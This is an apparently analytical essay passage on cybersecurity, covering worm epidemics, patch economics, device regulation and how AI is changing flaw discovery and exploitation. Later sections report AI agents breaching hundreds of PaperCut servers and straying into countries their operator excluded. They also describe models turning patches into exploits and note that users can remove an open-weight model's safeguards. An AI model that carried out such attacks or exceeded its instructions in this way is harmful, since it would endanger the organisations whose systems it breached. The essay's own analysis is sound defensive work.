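Changes to operating systems had already reduced two kinds of virus. Reports of viruses that infect program files fell dramatically after 1992, which Kephart and colleagues attributed to the spread of Windows 3.1. Windows tended to crash when such a virus was present, so users had to get rid of it even if they didn't know what was wrong. Viruses that hid in the part of a disk that starts the computer declined after Windows 95, under which most of them could not spread. These changes did not stop other kinds of virus, and by 1997 the most common virus in the world spread through Microsoft Word documents, using a feature meant for automating routine tasks.

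Microsoft made a more deliberate change after Slammer and another worm, Blaster, which attacked home PCs in August 2003. Windows XP had always included a firewall, a program that controls which network connections a computer accepts, but users had to turn it on. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned it on by default. The firewall blocked incoming connections that the computer had not requested, unless the user had made an exception. It did not need to recognise a worm, so it could work without waiting for a signature. This makes the change a redesign, even though the firewall is also software that blocks connections.

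The same update made it harder to exploit mistakes like the one that let in the Morris worm. On processors that supported it, Windows could mark areas of memory as data only, so that the computer would not run instructions hidden there. Microsoft also rebuilt important parts of Windows with a check that detects some overflows before they do harm. Attackers later learned to get round these protections by piecing together instructions already in legitimate programs, but that takes more skill.

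Default firewalls protect the machines behind them and also give everyone else more time to respond. In the epidemic model, a worm's growth rate depends on *V*, the number of vulnerable machines it can reach. If firewalls had hidden nine in ten of the machines Slammer infected, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 85 seconds, and it would have needed about 18 minutes to reach the remaining 7,500.

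Later worms provide some evidence that the update worked. Zotob, in August 2005, mainly hit Windows 2000, because a stranger could not exploit the same flaw over the network on an updated copy of XP. But from late 2008 Conficker infected millions of Windows machines, including many running XP. It got in where users had allowed file sharing through the firewall, and spread through weak passwords and USB sticks. The effect of Service Pack 2 is hard to separate from the effects of automatic updates and of home routers, which also block uninvited connections. Criminals also had less reason to release conspicuous worms once they could earn money from quiet botnets.

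A firewall does not protect against a message that the user chooses to open. According to MalwareTech, Emotet had infected 1.6 million systems by stealing victims' e-mail and replying to their unanswered messages before the authorities took it down in January 2021.

### WannaCry and luck

In May 2017 WannaCry showed that fast worms were still possible. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, for which Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, and encrypted victims' files to extort money. MalwareTech's estimates of how many computers it reached range from 3 million to 16 million. That is at least 40 times as many as Slammer reached, although far more computers were online by then.

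WannaCry encrypted the files on only a couple of hundred thousand computers. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins found the address in the worm's code and registered it to track the infection, not knowing that this would switch the ransomware off. The worm kept copying itself, and Hutchins says it still turns up in the automated attacks that reach any new server.

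Hutchins acted within hours, on his own initiative and at almost no cost, but his success is poor evidence that a defence will reliably appear. It depended on an off switch that the worm's creators had included, perhaps by mistake. Without it, the quickest remaining defences would have been to install the patch or disconnect the machine.

### Hutchins against the AI responders

Many security companies now argue that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can respond in time. Hutchins rejected both claims in September 2026 on his site, MalwareTech. He points out that Slammer and WannaCry moved at machine speed without AI, and that a language model is slow by comparison. A language model takes between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to read a text the length of his article.

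His main argument concerns a different kind of attack, in which criminals break into one computer and move through a company's network before encrypting everything. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes after breaking in to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds.

In that time, a company's software has to raise an alert, an analyst has to decide whether the alert is genuine, and other staff may have to agree on a response and carry it out. If this last stage, remediation, takes 30 minutes, the company would be too slow to stop the average human intruder even if an AI analyst judged the alert in a thousandth of a second. Hutchins writes that the whole process takes days in many companies.

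The 30 minutes is his own hypothetical figure, and the comparison is slightly oversimplified. Breakout means the intruder has gained one more machine or privilege, but does not yet control the network. A company that acts after 35 minutes has a harder job than one that acts after 25, but it may still prevent the worst of the damage. His general point still holds, because speeding up one stage cannot save more time than that stage takes.

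Hutchins would rather remove what an intruder needs to move through the network. When someone logs on to a Windows machine remotely, it may keep a scrambled version of their password in memory. An intruder can copy this and use it to log on elsewhere, often without unscrambling it. If a technician with wide privileges has recently connected, the intruder may gain access to much of the network. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps the scrambled passwords in a separate area that the intruder cannot read. Another feature gives every machine a different administrator password, so that a password stolen from one doesn't work on the others. These measures are in place before the attack begins, so their protection doesn't depend on how fast the intruder moves.

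### The case for automatic response

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that administrators could not conceivably respond to such a worm in time, so defences had to detect and respond to worms by themselves. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore and colleagues, had argued that prevention alone would probably not be enough, because widespread flaws would persist for the foreseeable future. Administrators also cannot fix flaws that nobody has discovered. A network filter can protect machines whose owners have done nothing, and it only needs to recognise the worm, which is much easier than understanding and repairing the flaw.

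This answer is strongest for new flaws in software that has to accept connections from strangers, such as a public web server. Hutchins replies that an intruder who uses an unknown flaw must still take familiar steps afterwards, like stealing passwords, which defenders can block or detect. That is a good reply for a criminal working through a company's network, but a weaker one for a worm like Slammer, which did its harm simply by spreading.

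The two sides also disagree less than Hutchins's title suggests. He wants companies to automate their response to alerts that are rarely wrong, such as those for attempts to copy stored passwords. Software would immediately disconnect the machine and lock the user's account, and staff would investigate afterwards. Most security products can already do this with fixed rules, without a language model. If a vendor's AI is also allowed to disconnect machines by itself, the 30-minute delay no longer applies in his calculation, and the two sides disagree only about whether the AI's judgement is accurate enough to trust.

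How accurate the software must be depends on what it disconnects. Suppose that wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $500 in lost work, while a successful ransom attack costs $1 million. Isolating the laptop is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.05% chance that it would prevent the attack. Sahami's mail filter, by contrast, needed a probability near 100% before it discarded a message. Wrongly disconnecting a server that a hospital needs to treat patients could cost as much as the attack, so a company would want to be far more certain before letting any software do so.

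## Deployment: fixes that exist but are not installed

Slammer and WannaCry both spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched, because many users had not installed the patches.

A mail provider's filter and ClueBot NG are each run centrally and protect millions of people, but a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Millions of owners must each decide whether to install it, and many would gain little from doing so.

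### Security as a shared good

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to refund it unless they could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud became widespread. American banks spent less on security but used the money better, because they bore the losses.

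The same problem appeared on the internet in early 2000, when attackers used hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that a computer user might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect her own machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon. He proposed making the operators of the networks that the traffic came from pay for the damage. They could then press their customers to install protection, or include it in the subscription.

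Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare an insecure computer to air pollution because its owner does not bear the full consequences of connecting it. Security is in this respect a public good, and people tend to provide too little of it because they benefit from each other's efforts whether or not they contribute. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways individual efforts can combine, which Anderson and Moore illustrate with a medieval city.

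- Total effort: safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as in a war of attrition. Botnets work like this, because each machine that an owner secures makes the flood of traffic slightly smaller.
- Weakest link: safety depends on whoever does least, as when each family guards one stretch of the city wall. An intruder who needs only one way into a company's network can use the one server that nobody patched.
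- Best defender: safety depends on whoever does most, as when two champions settle a dispute by single combat. Marcus Hutchins played this part against WannaCry when he registered the address that switched it off.

In a simple example, three firms share a system whose failure would cost them 20, 10 and 5. Each unit of effort costs a firm 1, and after *X* units of effective effort the chance of failure is *e*^(−*X*). A firm that would lose *v* gains *v* × *e*^(−*X*) per unit from a little more effort. It stops when that gain falls to 1, which is when the chance of failure is 1/*v*. Acting alone, the three firms would therefore stop when the chance of failure reached 5%, 10% and 20% respectively.

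| | What the firms do | Chance of failure | Chance if they minimised their joint costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The firm with most to lose does all the work | 5% | 2.9% |
| Weakest link | All match the firm with least to lose | 20% | 8.6% |
| Best defender | The firm with most to lose does all the work | 5% | 2.9% |

The table favours voluntary effort by assuming that the firm with the most to lose does the job in the best-defender case, and that the other firms trust the third to do its share in the weakest-link case. If a fourth firm that would lose only 2 joins, the total-effort system still fails 5% of the time, but the weakest-link system now fails half the time. Varian's model gives the same general result, that adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

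Writing a patch is a best-defender problem because one good patch serves every user of the program, but installing it is a total-effort or weakest-link problem. A society can therefore be very good at inventing defences but poor at deploying them. In the example, a firm that would lose less than 1 makes no effort, and the owner of a hijacked home computer is often in that position.

Another difficulty is that some protections are of little use until many others adopt them. Anderson and Moore report that secure versions of the internet's directory and routing systems had stalled for this reason by 2006, much as e-mail authentication did. SSH, a secure way to log in to a distant computer, spread because a firm could benefit from it without waiting for anyone else. Patches have this advantage too, at least where the flaw threatens the machine's owner.

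### How long machines stayed exposed

Nobody can install a patch for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. To find out how long attackers exploit such flaws before they become public, Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), used records of files that had appeared on 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any had been in circulation before the flaw became public. They found such files for 18 flaws. Their summary, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), adds that the early attacks on 11 of these flaws were previously unknown.

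The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* gives a range of 19 days to 30 months. The sample of 18 cases is small, and the method can only find flaws that somebody eventually discovered, so it may miss the longest-lived ones.

Once a flaw became public, attacks on it could increase 100,000-fold. For most people, the dangerous period therefore begins when the flaw is announced, which is usually also when they can first get a patch.

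Antonio Nappa and colleagues studied that period in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015). They followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, such as browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers over five years. For the typical flaw, owners had patched at most 14% of the vulnerable machines by the time an exploit (a working method of attack) appeared. Patches arrived sooner on security analysts' machines and in programs that updated themselves.

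Some users were still exposed after installing a patch, because programs often share code and the same flaw can exist in two programs on one computer. For 80 such flaws, the makers of the two programs released their patches up to 118 days apart, and many users patched one program but not the other.

Cleaning up infected machines took longer still. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten traced what became of Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows machines from late 2008. Defenders took over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This cut the botnet off from its owners, who abandoned it, and revealed the internet address of each infected machine that made contact. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected.

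Several countries had by then set up national anti-botnet centres, which worked with internet companies to warn the owners of infected machines and help them clean up. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that the centres had made no visible difference. A country's technological development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers.

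The study is a somewhat unfair test of the centres, because Conficker was no longer doing anything and some internet companies may have thought it not worth calling customers about. But some of the infected machines also carried GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins. The centres were a sponsored defence with good data on where the infections were, and they still failed to reach the owners.

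### Mirai, and owners with nothing to lose

Victims of Mirai, a program that began spreading in August 2016, had less reason to want their devices clean than Conficker's victims did. Mirai took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that it held about 600,000 devices at its peak.

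Its operators used the devices to flood other people's sites with traffic. In September they knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for days. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find many large websites, left people unable to reach Twitter, Netflix and others for much of the day.

Meanwhile, the infected cameras kept working, and they had no screens, so even a conscientious owner could easily have missed the problem. Researchers at Berkeley later estimated that the attack on Krebs had cost the devices' owners about $13.50 each in electricity and data, probably too little for most of them to notice. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the program soon reinfected it if the password was the same, and on some devices the owner could not change the password.

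Manufacturers had little more reason to act, since they had already sold the cameras. Anderson and Moore use George Akerlof's used-car example to explain why buyers do not reward secure products. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers offer $1,500 at most, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price drops towards $1,000. A shopper comparing two cameras cannot see which has the better software either, so a maker who spends more on security has trouble charging for it.

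An incident that November supports this explanation. A variant of Mirai attacked routers belonging to Deutsche Telekom's customers and crashed them instead of quietly taking them over. About 900,000 customers lost their connections, and the company supplied a fix within days. The technology was much the same as in the earlier attacks, but this time the people with the faulty devices suffered, and they could all complain to the same company.

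### Taking the decision away from the owner

If owners will not install a patch, the maker can do it for them. Google's Chrome browser, launched in 2008, downloaded and installed new versions without asking. Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei found in *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (2009) that three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome's users had the new version, compared with 85% for Firefox, which asked first, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Microsoft made updates compulsory for most home users with Windows 10 in 2015.

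This redesign turns the total-effort problem back into a best-defender one, since the maker's effort now protects everyone. Hosted software goes further, because the provider runs the only copy and can protect every customer with one patch. Companies made both changes mostly for their own reasons and without a mandate.

Many businesses still choose when to install updates on their servers, partly because a patch can break other software or require the server to be shut down. Hurried patching has caused outages. Automatic updating can't fix a cheap internet-connected camera whose maker never writes a patch, so governments have started to regulate such devices.

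Britain's rules took effect on 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. A connected consumer device must either have a password unique to that unit or let the user set one. The maker must also provide a way to report flaws and state how long it will supply security updates, although it can choose the period. The password rule would have closed Mirai's main way in, without anyone having to detect an infected camera.

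The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more, including most software as well as devices. It became law on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and, where practicable, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must normally supply those updates for at least five years.

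The British rule took effect almost eight years after August 2016, and the main European ones will take effect more than eleven years after it. Neither law secures the devices that people had already bought, which may stay in use for another decade. But the European act puts the duty on the party that can write the patch, as Anderson recommended, and buyers no longer need to judge security for themselves.

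### The gap in 2026

Organisations have more to lose from flaws than a camera owner does, but they have also been falling behind on fixing them. The best figures come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the 13,000 or more organisations in the study completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to completely fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

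In the same period, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. Flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report, according to its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The data predate the latest AI models, so they probably understate the current problem.

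Reduced effort did not cause the decline. Much of the data came from Qualys, which sells patch-management software, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) is the company's account of them. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on 50 machines counts 50 times. The table, calculated from Qualys's totals, shows what organisations had done by 28 days after a flaw entered the catalogue.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
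|---|---|---|
| Instances of catalogued flaws | 296 million | 527 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 27% (80 million) | 35% (184 million) |
| Closed by then | 216 million | 343 million |

Organisations closed almost 60% more instances than in the previous year, but their backlog still more than doubled. Abbasi concludes that people can hardly patch any faster, and that only automatic repair (the kind of product Qualys sells) can close the gap. His own figures fit that conclusion poorly. Four years earlier, 45% of instances (31 million of 69 million) were still open after 28 days, so organisations had been getting faster until the number of flaws jumped. The totals would also grow if Qualys monitored more machines.

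Abbasi's median of nine days is the time to close one instance of a flaw, while Verizon's 43 days is the time to fix the flaw completely. A company that patches 95 of its 100 servers in the first week and the last five in the seventh would do well on Abbasi's measure and badly on Verizon's. Verizon's measure better reflects the risk from an intruder who needs only one unpatched server.

Attackers, meanwhile, have become much quicker. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Greig's *Google* (2026) gives some of the figures. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

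Google's analysts attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws that only the attackers knew about. One group of attackers was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

CISA counted more than 67,000 new flaws by late September, while Google counted 141 that attackers had exploited. This suggests attackers use only about one in 500, so a company need not fix everything at once, but it does have to guess which flaws matter. In 2025, organisations fixed 12% of instances before CISA listed the flaw as exploited, down from 17%, even though the number they fixed that early rose by 30%.

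### PaperCut, and rumours

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. People were arguing about this long before AI could make the comparison. Anderson and Moore describe Eric Rescorla's proposal to disclose and patch less often, because exploits often come from patches and advisories. They also cite evidence against it. Public disclosure brought more attacks, but it made software makers respond faster, and the number of reported flaws declined over time.

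The case for disclosure assumed that owners had a reasonable time to install the patch. In August 2026 the users of PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices, had less than a week. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that the company issued emergency patches on 27 August for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began using AI agents to attack the same flaws. The security company GreyNoise, which reconstructed the campaign, found that the agents broke into their first real victim in under four hours.

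The main attack began on 1 September and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the next day the agents had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. They gained full control of the wider network at only 12 of these organisations, and GreyNoise did not know what the attacker meant to do with the rest.

The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise counted 20 victims in eight of those countries, including South Africa, Brazil and China. The agents were meant to do harm, but they also did harm that the attacker had tried to prevent.

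Administrators had only five days, compared with six months before Slammer. A company that installed every patch within nine days, or followed a two-week policy, would still have been open to the main attack. Other precautions helped. A network filter run by Cloudflare blocked at least one attempted break-in, and GreyNoise concluded that ordinary hardening still matters. The flaws were in versions of PaperCut that customers run and update themselves, though the company also sells a hosted version.

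Attackers may no longer even need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that AI agents could locate a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. According to a post quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

Open-source projects usually handle a serious flaw under an embargo. The finder tells the maintainers privately, they prepare a patch and warn the main distributors, and everyone publishes on an agreed day. Some details have always leaked during this period, but the arrangement still worked because turning a hint into an exploit took a skilled person a long time. The programmer Simon Willison agrees with Madhavapeddy that current embargo practices seem incompatible with the speed at which this can now be done. The evidence is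 one maintainer's experience with one flaw, so it does not show how often a rumour would be enough to build an exploit, but an attacker can try every rumour with little effort.

### Those with the fewest resources

Averages hide large differences between organisations. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish leading-edge organisations, such as the biggest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

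Murphy and Stone think this neglect was often a reasonable bet. Until recently, attacks were expensive because they needed skilled people at many stages, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Suppose a criminal could expect to make $300 from breaking into a small school, but the job took $1,000 worth of skilled labour. The attack would not be worthwhile. If AI agents do the same job for $10, it becomes worthwhile, even though the school's computers are as secure as before.

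Tabarrok's mechanism, in which defenders spend more as the value under threat rises, does not fit this case well. The school never had an adequate defence, but it was not worth attacking. Its danger rises because the attacker's costs fall, and its budget does not grow to match. Murphy and Stone expect such organisations to invest more in security, but probably only after suffering substantial damage, since companies tend to raise their spending sharply after a successful attack.

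They acknowledge that some of the leading companies' security reaches everyone else through phones and hosted services. AI that finds and repairs flaws could also help, but a repair still has to be installed on each machine. Some of the organisations that the PaperCut attacker penetrated most deeply had not installed patches from 2021. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that schools, universities and other educational bodies accounted for 204 of the 440 servers. GreyNoise attributes this to who buys PaperCut rather than to deliberate targeting, so the attacker did not need to single out poorly defended institutions to hit many of them.

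## Equal tools: whether automated attack and automated defence advance together

A program that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's maker, who can then repair them. Zuckerberg's condition that everyone should have similar models rests on this reasoning, which is broadly right about finding flaws. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, trained its model GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That skill is equally useful to attackers and defenders. But they do different things with the flaws they find, so having the same tools may not benefit them equally.

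### Two searches of the same program

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine an attacker and a defender searching the same software. The attacker gains a usable flaw only by finding one that the defender has missed. Suppose the software contains *N* flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find *A* and *D* of them respectively. The expected number of usable flaws is

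min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. If both sides have the same tools, and so the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, the expression becomes *Np*(1 − *p*). The table gives its values for a program with 100 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, flaws the defender has missed |
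|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 70% | 70 | 21 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, attackers benefit until each side finds half the flaws, and defenders benefit after that. When both sides search badly, they seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both improve, their findings overlap more, until the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds.

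An average of one usable flaw still leaves the defender exposed, because an intruder needs only one. If each side independently finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If each side finds 90%, the attacker is almost certain to have one.

Some kinds of conflict have no turning point. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a warship. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. Software defenders do better in the long run only because they can, in principle, find every vulnerability.

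That hope depends on three assumptions. The pool of flaws must be finite, and new code must not add to it. Defenders have to repair flaws promptly, because in the model a flaw known to both sides is harmless. And defenders need tools at least as good as the attackers', which depends partly on who builds the tools and who gets them first.

### Where the defensive tools came from

DARPA ran its Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. The entrants' systems found, exploited and patched flaws without human help, but only in simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes a system built for DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA evidently did not think that the market would extend this automation to real open-source software, because it launched the later contest in 2023 to do so.

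In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems worked unaided for about 143 hours on programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 77% that Bengio and colleagues attribute to a single system seems to be an early figure for all seven together. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave 54 out of 70, before the organisers corrected the number of planted flaws.

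The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them. In *SoK*, a detailed study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task understates the cost of a repair. It is the average cost of a successful submission, which could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw existed, or a correct judgement on somebody else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. That overstates what one good system would cost, since seven teams were duplicating one another's work, but it is closer to the cost of a repair.

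The top three teams won a combined $8.5 million, and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 worth of access to their models. DARPA and a US health research agency then added $1.4 million for teams that used the technology in critical infrastructure.

Google developed its own tool for finding software flaws, Big Sleep, without a contest. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) reports in *Certifying Ghosts* that Big Sleep found a hidden memory error in SQLite, a database program, in November 2024. Google had its own reasons for wanting safer software and no law required the work, so Big Sleep counts as unprompted. Not every tool of this kind needed DARPA's money, then, but we can't tell from this case how many companies without Google's resources would have built one.

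Anthropic's work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is less clear-cut. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Both companies stood to benefit and neither was compelled to take part, but they coordinated the work. Mozilla later gained early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic built that model for commercial reasons, but giving chosen defenders access before attackers can get it has to be planned, so the head start counts as sponsored.

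| Defence | How it arose | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge systems (2016) | Government contest | Sponsored |
| Big Sleep (2024) | Google's own project | Unprompted |
| AI Cyber Challenge systems (2025) | Government contest, with donations from AI companies | Sponsored |
| Search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Joint work by two companies | Borderline |
| Early access to Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 (2026) | AI companies chose who went first | Sponsored |

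No one mandated any of these. The strongest argument that defences emerge unprompted is that commercial competition produced the language models, and almost any defender can now build on them. The weakest is defenders' head start, because it lasts only as long as the companies with the best models choose to restrict access to them.

### Whether the pool runs dry

The contest had a fixed set of 63 planted flaws, and the seven systems together still missed nine. The flaws were not exceptionally difficult, since Zhang and colleagues found 34 of them with a standard automated testing method that used no language model. Several teams lost more to crashes and full disks than to hard problems. A defender in ordinary conditions would have the same trouble, so the situation in the model's last row, where each side finds 99%, is some way off.

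According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to stronger models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering out their mistakes.

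Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* looks forward to a time when defenders can win "decisively". Until now, it says, the industry had quietly accepted that it could not eliminate exploits, and had tried to make them too expensive for all but the richest attackers. The April figures show that a determined software maker can remove flaws very quickly. They also show that years of skilled work had missed hundreds of them, and the next model may find hundreds more.

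A good way to estimate how many flaws remain is to compare two independent searches. If one finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 30 in common, the second search has caught half of what the first one found. It has probably caught about half of all the flaws, so the total is roughly 100. If the searches hardly overlap, the total is much larger. A count of repaired flaws, even a large one, does not show how many are left.

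In the model the two sides search independently, but attackers and defenders who use the same AI may well find the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 50 flaws out of 100. If their searches are independent, the defender will on average have found 25 of the attacker's 50, leaving 25 usable. If the defender has found 40 of them, only 10 are usable. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might help defenders in this way, perhaps by enough to cancel the attackers' early advantage.

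Programmers keep introducing new flaws, so defenders gain in the long run only if they find flaws faster than they are added. Firefox may reach that point, but there is no sign of this yet across software as a whole. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026). Some of that growth comes from defenders, who must publish flaws before they can reduce the number that remain.

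### Repairing what the search finds

AI can write a patch quickly, but it is harder to tell whether the patch is correct. In the DARPA final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents on the planted flaws and had experts examine every patch that passed the automatic checks. One was Claude Code, a general programming tool. Of its 53 patches that passed, 20 (38%) were wrong. Some stopped the program crashing without removing the underlying mistake. One patch to an image program made it draw the wrong colours along edges, and another introduced a memory leak. The best contest systems did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were still wrong.

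Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model charges, and checking them took a person-week of expert time. When finding and patching flaws is this cheap, most of the remaining work is deciding whether a patch is safe to release. Mozilla has paid staff to do this, but volunteer maintainers have to do it in their spare time.

Garrity's *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) illustrates the backlog. By 21 July 2026, maintainers had released patches for only 27 of 1,611 AI-discovered flaws with a 90-day disclosure deadline. This figure probably understates their progress, because it appears to come from a public ledger that Anthropic launched in May and had not updated, and because the deadline for many of the flaws had not yet passed. Garrity separately traced 126 of Anthropic's findings to published entries in the public catalogue of flaws, but Anthropic had announced more than 23,000,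 so either most were still waiting or many were not worth an entry.

Releasing a patch carries a risk, because turning one into an attack now takes much less skill. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches and found that it could turn eight of them into working exploits by itself. It did the same with eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of its flaws private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if attackers can build an exploit from the fix alone.

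Attackers do not need the best model for this either. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, built exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The assumption that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender knows about it therefore fails briefly even for Mozilla, which patches faster than almost anybody, and for much longer where owners are slow to install patches.

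Estimates of how long defenders have before a flaw is exploited depend on the measure. Mayoral-Vilches cites data in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. VulnCheck measures the time until there is evidence of an attack using the flaw, and its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Both medians cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers could or did exploit.

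### How long a head start lasts

Defenders currently have better access to the tools than attackers do. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Criminals can try to get round this with false identities or stolen accounts, or they can wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its users or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

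It is getting easier to estimate how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed models at cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI judged that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months based on tests of earlier models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, also judged GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

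The gap can look smaller on a single test. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimate uses a broader index and is probably the better guide, but an attacker may need only the one skill that the open model is already good at.

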